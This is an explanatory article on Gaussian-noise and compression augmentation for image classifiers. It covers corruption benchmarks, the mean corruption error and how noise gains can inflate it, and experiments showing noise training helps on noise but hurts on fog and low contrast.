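# Training image classifiers on Gaussian noise and compressed images: what it protects against and where it fails

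## Image corruptions, training on them, and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled, most of which are sharp and well exposed. The pictures it receives in use are often worse. A sensor in poor light adds grain, a moving camera smears edges, fog reduces contrast, and a messaging service compresses the file. Researchers call a change like these a corruption if it lowers the quality of the image but leaves the object in it recognisable. People cope with most corruptions easily, but neural networks cope much less well. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that mistakes a bicycle for a motorbike.

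Image corruptions can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network commonly used in this research, classifies 76.1% of clean test images correctly but averages 39.2% on a standard set of corrupted ones, according to Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Specialised classifiers can lose even more. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.57% accuracy on clean images, but only 23.85% at the strongest of five brightness increases. JPEG compression did much less harm, with accuracy staying above 95% through the fourth level and dropping to 67.81% at the fifth. The paper attributes this resilience partly to the image collection itself being in JPEG format. Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem. *Robustness of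 Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a blur imitating frosted glass lowers accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, by 9.4%.

One simple defence against image corruption is to train the network on corrupted images. Noise augmentation adds random noise to training images and keeps their labels, so a grainy bicycle is still labelled "bicycle". Compression augmentation does the same with images that have been compressed, usually as JPEGs, which save space by discarding fine detail. Neither method needs new photographs or a new network design, and neither slows the network down in use. However, developers seldom know which corruptions the network will encounter later. Published results conflict on whether training on noise helps a network classify foggy images.

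### The training objective

A classifier $f_\theta$ has a large number of adjustable weights, written θ, and gives each possible label a probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Noise augmentation keeps the loss and the label and changes only the input. In the form that Rusak and colleagues use, the aim is

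$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)} \big[\, L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \,\big]$$

Here x is an image from the training data D, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and y is its label. The noise δ contains one random number for each colour value of each pixel. N(0, σ²I) means that each number is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. Because the numbers are independent, the result looks like fine grain rather than blotches or streaks. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, since an ordinary image cannot hold values outside that range.

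On the 0 to 255 scale, σ = 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. Roughly two thirds of the values then move by less than 25 levels, and one in twenty by more than 50. At σ = 0.5 the standard deviation is about 127 levels, half the range. Even a mid-grey pixel is then clipped at one of the two limits about one time in three, so the noise that reaches the network is not quite Gaussian.

The formula leaves several choices open. Rusak and colleagues add noise to only half the images in each training batch, to preserve accuracy on clean ones. They either fix σ or draw it from a short list, and they fine-tune a network that has already been trained, while others start from random weights. Because these choices differ between studies, two experiments on "Gaussian noise" may not have tested the same training method.

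It helps to set this objective beside the one a developer would really like to minimise. Yang and colleagues write it as an average of the loss over all corruptions h in some space H:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim H}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[\, L(f_\theta(h(x)),\, y) \,\big]$$

Noise augmentation trains the network on a single corruption from H instead of the whole space. Its objective does not reward recognising objects through fog or blur. Any accuracy gain on those corruptions is a by-product, known as transfer, and only testing can establish it.

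### Random corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Much research on robustness is about adversarial perturbations rather than corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to fool a given network, often by following the network's gradients. A corruption such as fog is not aimed at any network, so it is the same whichever network classifies the image.

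*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$, over a set C of corruptions, weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure, commonly the minimum of $P(f(x+\delta)=y)$ over all perturbations δ smaller than a fixed budget b. A network can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Rusak and colleagues tested a 152-layer ResNet that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. It correctly classified 4.6% of foggy images, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary ResNet of the same depth, and 9.3% of images with altered contrast, compared with 42.8%.

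Robustness to random corruption and robustness to attacks are somewhat related, however. The same group found that a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise withstood weak attacks somewhat better than an ordinary one (49.0% against 41.1% under one kind of attack). Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against attacks still made predictions steadier under mild everyday changes to small images, even though attackers had since broken it. Researchers still dispute how much one kind of robustness improves the other. The subject here is random corruption.

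### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The usual test of robustness to image corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; impulse noise, a coloured salt-and-pepper effect |
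| Blur | defocus; frosted glass; motion; zoom |
| Weather | snow; frost; fog; brightness |
| Digital | contrast; elastic distortion; pixelation; JPEG compression |

The grouping of corruptions is partly a convention. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026), for instance, classes brightness as a digital corruption, so a reader comparing group averages has to check which corruptions each group includes.

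Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. For Gaussian noise, the five values of σ are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, or roughly 20 to 97 grey levels. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so that each image gets its own fog cloud, for example. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions and severities to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and show ten classes of object. Testing on it takes much less computation, but the results may not carry over to larger images. In an earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that tests on images this small did not predict robustness on larger ones.

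The benchmark's rules forbid training networks on its images, because the 15 corruptions stand in for all the corruptions a network might encounter, and a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. The 2018 version also ruled out training on any of the 75 corruption settings. The 2019 version discourages this and calls for researchers to disclose it, but expressly allows training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. It also supplies four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation).

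Gaussian-noise augmentation trains the network on one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, although it uses none of the benchmark's images. Rusak and colleagues mark this overlap by printing a score in brackets wherever the network had trained on a corruption that is also in the test.

The rule against training on the test corruptions is much less effective for the newest models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images like those in ImageNet-C. A network trained on such a collection has already seen similar corruptions, even if nobody intended it. The benchmark is a better test of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions for networks trained only on ImageNet, such as the standard ResNet-50.

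### The mean corruption error

Corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, an early and fairly weak classifier. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that a network gets wrong on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error on c, and the mean corruption error (mCE), are

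$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}, \qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} CE_c$$

Researchers normally multiply both by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. For Gaussian noise, Rusak and colleagues measured accuracies of 29.3% for ResNet-50 and 11.4% for AlexNet, averaged over the five severities. The errors are 70.7% and 88.6%, and their ratio gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80. On brightness, ResNet-50 has an error of 32%, which gives a corruption error of 57. Its mean over all fifteen corruptions is 76.7.

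mCE falls when a network simply becomes more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from each corrupted error before dividing, and on that measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. A fair test of noise augmentation therefore compares the same architecture with and without it, and reports clean accuracy too. Small differences between papers also call for caution, because research groups have used slightly different image pipelines and AlexNet figures, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out. Newer networks score much lower. Yang and colleagues list 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, which was trained with a modern recipe, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for a model with seven billion parameters. Given what Li and colleagues found in web data, it is hard to treat the scores of very large models as evidence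 about unseen corruptions.

There is a more serious trap for anyone judging noise augmentation. Suppose a network scores 80 on every corruption, so that its mCE is 80. Training on noise halves its score on the three noise types and changes nothing else. The new mCE is

$$\frac{3\times 40 + 12\times 80}{15} = 72$$

The eight-point improvement in the example comes entirely from noise, which makes up a fifth of the benchmark. The network is no better on blur, weather or digital corruptions than it was before. Hendrycks and Dietterich obtained about the same improvement by replacing ResNet-50 with the stronger ResNeXt-50 (76.7 to 68.2). A big enough gain on noise alone can therefore look like a general gain in robustness when averaged over the whole benchmark.

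The remedy is a non-noise score, which averages over the twelve corruptions other than Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. In the example it stays at 80. In a real test, Rusak and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise at the benchmark's own five strengths. mCE fell from 77 to 65, and the scores on the three noise types fell from 80, 82 and 83 to 37, 39 and 39. The twelve remaining scores in their table average about 76 before training and 72 after, so the benefit did transfer to other corruptions, but the gain there was far smaller than the overall fall in mCE. Nearly nine of the twelve points of improvement came from the noise types. Leaving out only Gaussian noise would not be enough, because the scores on shot and impulse noise improved just as much, although the network had not trained on them.

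Compression augmentation has the same problem, because JPEG is also one of the 15 corruptions. If a network halved its JPEG score from 80 to 40 and gained nothing elsewhere, its mCE would fall from 80 to 77.3. Its non-noise score would also fall, from 80 to 76.7, since JPEG is among the twelve corruptions that remain. Judging compression training therefore requires leaving JPEG out as well. Even then, training and test are not completely separate, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the "Gaussian noise" images were compressed after the noise was added.

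A lower mCE after augmentation doesn't show how far the gain extends, so the experiments test three things separately. The first is whether a network trained on noisy or compressed images does better on other single corruptions, such as fog or blur. The second is whether it does better on compound degradations, where several corruptions affect the same image one after another, as when a grainy night picture is compressed. The third is whether the gain holds on photographs degraded by real cameras and real weather, where no one chose the corruption or set its severity.

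## Networks trained on one kind of noise and tested on another

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether training on noise helps a network classify blurred images, and vice versa. They chose these two corruptions because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. They fine-tuned copies of VGG16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet, on noisy images, blurred images, or both, and kept half of each batch clean. The noise was Gaussian, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 100 on the 0 to 255 scale (up to about 0.39 on a 0 to 1 scale), and the blur had a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. The scores below come from a test on 50 ImageNet classes. Each is the area under the curve of accuracy against severity, scaled so that 1 means perfect accuracy at every severity.

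| Training images | Score on noise | Score on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Training on noise raised the noise score by 0.25 but the blur score by only 0.02. Training on blur greatly improved the blur score and slightly lowered the noise score. On three other image collections, training on one corruption never raised the score on the other by more than 0.05. A single network could learn to handle both corruptions, with a slightly lower blur score, but only by training on both. Dodge and Karam instead kept separate networks for clean, noisy and blurred images and added a small network that sets the weight of each. This scored 0.78 and 0.68, but it has three times as many parameters and still needs a separate network for every corruption that may occur.

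### Comparisons with people

A network may score low on noisy images only because the noise has destroyed the information needed to identify the object. Testing people is a way to check, because if they can still name the object, the image contains enough information. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to sort dogs into ten breeds. They used noise with σ up to 200, because people in preliminary tests still did well at 100. Fine-tuning on the relevant corruption helped the networks, but they remained far less accurate than the people. The comparison favored the people, who could look at each picture for as long as they liked, while the networks had 25 training images per breed.

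Soon afterwards, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reported a laboratory experiment with 39,680 human responses and much shorter viewing times. The experiment included uniform noise, which adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel, with all values equally likely. Raising the width w from 0 to 0.1 lowered human accuracy from 80.5% to 75.1%. VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet from 81.7% to 34.0%, and AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%. At widths of 0.6 and above, GoogLeNet and AlexNet labelled almost every image "bottle".

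None of those networks had trained on noise. Dodge and Karam (2017) objected in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* that this gave people an unfair advantage, since they may have seen distorted images before. In their test, eight people saw pictures from a few easily distinguished categories for a tenth of a second each. Fine-tuned networks came close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion, but people did better at the highest levels.

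### Twelve manipulations and three kinds of training set

The Tübingen group then trained networks on distorted images too. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 human responses across twelve image manipulations. Some were corruptions in the ordinary sense, such as uniform noise, low contrast and blur (low-pass filtering). Others were further from anything a camera does:

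- removing colour, or replacing colours with their opposites;
- rotating the image;
- keeping only fine detail (high-pass filtering);
- phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image, and power equalisation, which gives those patterns the same strengths in every image;
- three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles an image's local or global structure.

Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain. Observers clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair, so random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Five or six people took part in most experiments. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people on the colour changes and worse on everything else. The gap was small for low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation,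 and larger for uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and the eidolons.

For the training experiments, the group used ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, starting from random weights. The training images covered the same 16 categories and made up about a fifth of ImageNet. The group used nine image types: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass, phase noise, rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. They left out eidolons because these took too long to compute.

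| Networks | Training images | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A9 | One image type each | 100 |
| B1 to B9 | Uniform noise and one other type, half each | 200 |
| C1 and C2 | All types but one: C1 without uniform noise, C2 without salt-and-pepper | 200 |

The training program drew the severity at random from the levels used in testing. It applied only one manipulation per image, so no network was trained on, say, a rotated image with added blur. The noisy images were a partial exception, because the program converted them to grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding either kind of noise.

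Each specialised network beat the human observers by a large margin on the manipulation it had trained on. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a standard architecture with standard training can handle even strong distortions if the test images are distorted in the same way as the training images. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks had not done so well. The amount of data may be one reason, since a fifth of ImageNet is roughly a quarter of a million pictures. The human scores come from people who saw each image for only a fifth of a second. Li and colleagues gave observers 2.5 seconds in their benchmark, which kept the 16-category design.

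Transfer to other manipulations was poor. Compared with training on ordinary colour images, training on one manipulation slightly improved accuracy on some others and reduced it on others. A network trained on uniform noise scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa.

Adding a second type to the training data did not clearly help. The B networks did better than the A networks on their training types and a few others, but they had also trained for twice as long. B9 beat A9 on uniform noise, which both had trained on, so the longer training could account for much of the improvement.

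C1 and C2 provide the strongest evidence of failed transfer. Each reached high accuracy on all eight types in its training set, so the network had enough capacity to handle many distortions at once. But accuracy on the noise left out of training was 11 to 14%, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. The failure cannot be explained by the test images being grey and low in contrast, because C1 and C2 had each trained on one of the two noises, and both noises were applied to the same kind of grey, low-contrast picture.

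### Why similar-looking noises can differ for a network

Geirhos and colleagues used uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which change pixel values in different ways. They first cut the contrast to 30%, which turns a pixel value v into 0.3v + 0.35, so every pixel ends up between 0.35 and 0.65. Uniform noise then adds a separate random amount between -w and w to each pixel. At w = 0.35, the values can fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and almost every pixel has changed. Salt-and-pepper noise instead turns each pixel black or white with probability p and leaves the rest unchanged, so every value is 0, 1 or between 0.35 and 0.65.

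The difference remains when the two noises are about equally strong. Uniform noise of width w has a standard deviation of w/√3, which is 0.20 at w = 0.35. Salt-and-pepper noise on a mid-grey image has a standard deviation of 0.5√p, which is 0.22 at p = 0.2. Both images look grainy to a person, but uniform noise changes almost every pixel somewhat, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves four in five pixels unchanged and destroys all the information in the rest.

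A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise can therefore do well by ignoring black and white pixels and relying on the grey ones. On uniform noise at w = 0.35, the same method discards almost no pixels and relies on values that are nearly all wrong. With stronger uniform noise, at w = 0.9, clipping turns 44.4% of pixels black or white, but the remaining grey ones are still unreliable.

The opposite failure, in networks trained on uniform noise and tested on salt-and-pepper noise, is harder to explain this way. Averaging neighbouring pixels is a sensible method for uniform noise, since positive and negative errors tend to cancel, and it should help somewhat with salt-and-pepper noise too. In any case, this explanation is an inference from the noise settings, because Geirhos and colleagues measured the failure but did not test what caused it.

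Later evidence suggests that a difference in pixel distributions is not enough to prevent transfer. Gaussian noise, like uniform noise, changes practically every pixel, so both differ from salt-and-pepper noise in much the same way. Yet in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) found that a 19-layer network trained on Gaussian noise and clean images coped well with salt-and-pepper noise made by the Tübingen group's method. Rusak and colleagues' Gaussian-trained ResNet-50 also improved greatly on impulse noise, the coloured form of salt-and-pepper noise.

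C2 failed on salt-and-pepper noise even though it had trained on ordinary colour photographs as well as uniform noise, so clean images in the training data do not explain the difference. Both successful networks had ordinary ImageNet training before any training on noise, while C2 started from random weights. The successful networks also trained on Gaussian rather than uniform noise. None of these experiments varies one of those factors while holding the other fixed, so the reason for the conflicting results remains open.

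Jang and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with a cloudier noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Training on one type of noise mainly helped with that type, although a single network could learn both.

### The argument from unlimited distortions

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that, in their setting, training on distorted images cannot close the gap between networks and people. They argued that nobody can train on every distortion because "the space of possible distortions is literally unlimited". Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that such training "may be insufficient".

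A network can learn to recognise dogs from a finite number of photographs, even though the number of possible photographs of dogs is unlimited. Similarly, if protection transferred well between distortions, training on a modest selection could protect a network against many it had never seen. The argument that training fails because the possible distortions are unlimited therefore also depends on the premise that training on some distortions does little to protect against others.

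The experiments support this premise for two noises left out of training, each tested with one architecture and one set of eight training types, but not for distortions in general. The researchers chose uniform noise for the B networks because it seemed to be among the hardest distortions for every network. They did not train a network on everything except blur, or on everything except low contrast, where transfer might have been better. They also did not apply several manipulations to the same training image, which would have given the networks a much wider variety of examples.

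The noises were also often very strong, and neither was Gaussian. The images had only 30% of their original contrast, so the noise's standard deviation should be divided by 0.3 to compare it fairly with noise on ordinary images. By that measure, and ignoring clipping, uniform noise at w = 0.2 is about as strong as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38, the highest severity in ImageNet-C. Three of the eight widths used in training were larger than 0.2. The strongest salt-and-pepper noise replaced 95% of the pixels. Rusak and colleagues later objected that these severities were vastly higher than their own. The results are therefore weak evidence about mild Gaussian noise augmentation, the form developers are most likely to use.

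Geirhos and colleagues use people as proof that general robustness is possible, since their observers coped with most of the manipulations in the experiment despite never having met many of those exact ones before. This is a good reason to think that a visual system need not encounter every distortion in advance. It is less clear that people manage without any training on distortions, since they have spent years looking through rain, glare and darkness. The group also collected no human responses to salt-and-pepper noise, one of the two noises in question, and relied on informal comparisons to suggest that people would find it about as easy as uniform noise.

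The group's own later work further weakens the 2018 argument's premise that training on some image changes rarely improves accuracy on others. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, twelve of them adapted from the 2018 experiments. Three versions of SimCLR, a network that learns from images without labels, did markedly better on uniform noise than other networks trained without labels. Their training had included random cropping, colour changes and blur, but no noise. Networks trained with labels and the same image changes behaved the same way, so the gain came from those changes and not from learning without labels.

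The size of the training set had a larger effect than any of this. The best networks in the 2021 comparison, some trained on hundreds of millions of images, matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets. This shows that developers can reach human-level accuracy on many distortions without listing them all beforehand. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the training images may have included some of the test conditions. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this for CLIP, whose 400 million captioned training pictures probably included many grey and low-contrast photographs.

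## What Gaussian-noise training costs on fog and low contrast

Geirhos and colleagues trained on strong noise in grey, low-contrast pictures and saw little benefit on other corruptions. Training on ordinary colour photographs with Gaussian noise has more mixed effects. It makes classifiers better at handling several other corruptions but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on each corruption separately in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

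For every training image, their program drew σ uniformly between 0 and an upper bound, then added noise of that strength. The network therefore trained on many faintly noisy images as well as very noisy ones. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network from 2015, on ImageNet with a bound of 0.4. They tested it on twelve of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions, leaving out motion blur, snow and frost because software problems prevented them from producing those. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

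| Corruption | Clean training | Noise training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | +28.8 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | +28.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | +27.2 |
| Frosted glass | 26.4 | 39.4 | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8 | 51.8 | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 | +7.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 46.8 | 51.6 | +4.8 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | +3.1 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | +1.4 |
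| Brightness | 68.6 | 68.8 | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | −6.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | −6.2 |

Noise training raised average accuracy on the nine corruptions other than noise from 46.4% to 49.4%, despite the losses on fog and contrast. Those two losses depended heavily on severity. In the lightest fog, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 65.1%, little more than the loss on clean images (75.9% to 74.2%). In the heaviest fog, it fell from 51.0% to 39.6%. At the fourth level of contrast reduction it fell from 30.7% to 17.3%, and at the fifth from 9.7% to 2.8%. Ford and colleagues applied these corruptions in memory, but on the JPEG files distributed as ImageNet-C, the average loss on fog disappears.

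The losses were much larger on CIFAR-10-C, where the group trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet. Training with σ up to 0.1 lowered average accuracy from 90.4% to 71.5% on fog and from 92.2% to 58.9% on contrast. At the strongest contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%, while random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. Raising the maximum σ to 0.4 lowered the averages further, to 51.8% on fog and 41.5% on contrast.

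Training with σ up to 0.1 still raised average accuracy across the fifteen corruptions in the group's CIFAR test from 76.3% to 81.2%. All of the improvement came from the three noise types, and average accuracy on the other twelve fell from 80.7% to 79.4%.

### How noise training moves the decision boundary

Ford and colleagues also described geometrically what noise training does. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary. Gaussian noise moves the point in a random direction, but only the part of the movement perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. If noise of strength σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is therefore

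$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a fraction μ of a standard normal distribution lies. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has its boundary 0.23 away from the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR image is much further from the original, at a distance of σ√3072, or about 5.5. Nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, so it doesn't cause errors.

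By the same equation, noise training can lower a linear classifier's error rate at a fixed σ only by moving the boundary farther from the image. Cutting errors at σ = 0.1 from 1% to 0.1%, for example, would require increasing that distance from 0.23 to 0.31. Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the relation on real ones. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the linear prediction, and noise training increased both this σ and the distance to the nearest error on average.

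This geometry suggests why a wider margin against noise might not protect against fog. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves an image 5.5 units in total, but only about 0.1 along any one direction chosen in advance. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) found that fog moves CIFAR-10 images by an average of 2.8 units at the lowest severity and 10.2 at the highest. If much of that movement lies along a few directions, fog moves images much further in those directions than noise training did. This is an inference from the distances, and it could explain why fog accuracy fails to improve, but not why it falls.

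### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

One reason for the fall is that noise training makes a network less responsive to changes in its input, including useful ones. For small σ this follows from expanding the loss around the clean image. The first-order term vanishes because the noise averages zero, and the mixed second-order terms vanish because the noise values are independent. What remains is

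$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[L(x+\delta)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

With a squared-error loss, L = (f(x) − y)², the extra term becomes

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + \sigma^2 \big(f(x)-y\big)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The first sum is large when small changes to pixels produce large changes in the output. The second has no lower bound, so the whole expression is awkward to use directly as a penalty. *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that, for training, the penalty reduces to a form with only first derivatives. Roughly, the best network predicts the average of y for each x, so the errors f(x) − y cancel in the second sum. The remaining penalty is a Tikhonov regulariser, a standard way to favour smooth functions.

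Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) had already described the same effect in another way in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. A network trained on noisy inputs in effect learns a smoothed version of the function it would otherwise learn, and the noise distribution determines the amount of smoothing. They also noted that training needs many more examples to average out the noise.

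Gaussian-noise training penalizes a network equally for responding to random grain and to the faint edge of a wing. A low-contrast picture contains only small differences between pixels, so a network that responds weakly to small differences should classify it less accurately.

Experiments by Kireev and colleagues support this account. They trained one network without noise but with a direct penalty on its sensitivity to the input. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.6% to 78.3%, but accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.1% on fog and from 76.4% to 68.1% on contrast. Penalizing sensitivity is therefore enough to cause such losses. Noise training had a larger effect, raising the average to 80.5% and reducing fog accuracy to 71.5%. It is equivalent to a sensitivity penalty only for small σ, and noise with σ up to 0.4 is well outside that range.

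### From fine detail to coarse structure

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used spatial frequency to investigate why noise training favours some features of an image over others. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and make up its coarse structure, such as a bright sky over a dark field. High-frequency waves vary from pixel to pixel and make up edges and texture.

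Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The noise therefore does little to coarse structure but can swamp fine detail. A network trained on noise should learn to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, so they disturb the structure the network relies on.

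This matters only because fine detail helps to identify objects. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures with all but the highest frequencies removed. People can barely see anything in such pictures, but the networks still classified more than half of them correctly.

To test the explanation, the group added one wave at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the error rate. A network trained on clean images made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. The increase was larger in a CIFAR-10 test with random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, where the noise-trained network made more than twice as many errors as the clean-trained one.

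In another test, the group trained a ResNet-50 without added noise, using a filter in front of the network to remove either high or low frequencies from the images. If noise-trained networks do badly on fog because they rely on coarse structure, a network trained without fine detail should do badly on it too. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Frosted glass | Fog | Contrast |
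|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 44.9 | 41.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Noise training, σ up to 0.4 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 52.2 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| Filter removing fine detail | 70.8 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
| Filter removing the coarsest structure | 75.0 | 39.8 | 34.6 | 64.6 | 49.1 |

Like noise training, removing fine detail raised accuracy on noise and frosted glass and lowered it on fog and low contrast. Removing the coarsest structure reversed this pattern. This is good evidence that the balance between coarse and fine information affects performance on fog, because the filters changed that balance directly. On CIFAR-10, however, removing the coarsest structure lowered accuracy on every corruption, though much less on fog than on noise.

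The frequency explanation fails an important test, however, because training on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make a network less accurate in fog, not more. Yin and colleagues made noise that matched the typical strength of fog at each frequency. Training on it made the network more robust to low-frequency waves, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure because photographs contain much more coarse structure. The noise also does not combine the waves in the way real fog does.

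Frequency also doesn't fully explain the results on blur. Blur mainly affects high frequencies, so noise training should help with it, and on ImageNet it generally did. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy on motion blur fell from 81.2% to 71.6% in Ford and colleagues' tests and from 80.8% to 77.2% in Yin and colleagues'. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also found that the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive depend on its training data, training method and architecture.

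Other kinds of augmentation avoid the losses on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image changes that an automated search had selected to improve clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast changes, which overlap with the benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, the remaining mixture raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast. On shot noise, it helped less than Gaussian-noise training did (78.3% against 92.3%).

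The same group also trained networks on every available corruption except the one being tested, always at the same severity. Geirhos and colleagues got a very different result from a similar experiment with held-out noises. Here, accuracy on contrast rose to 90.2%, fog stayed about level at 90.6%, and impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%. But the networks had trained on corruptions closely related to some of the test ones, such as shot noise when the test was impulse noise, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle wholly unfamiliar corruptions.

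### A worked illustration

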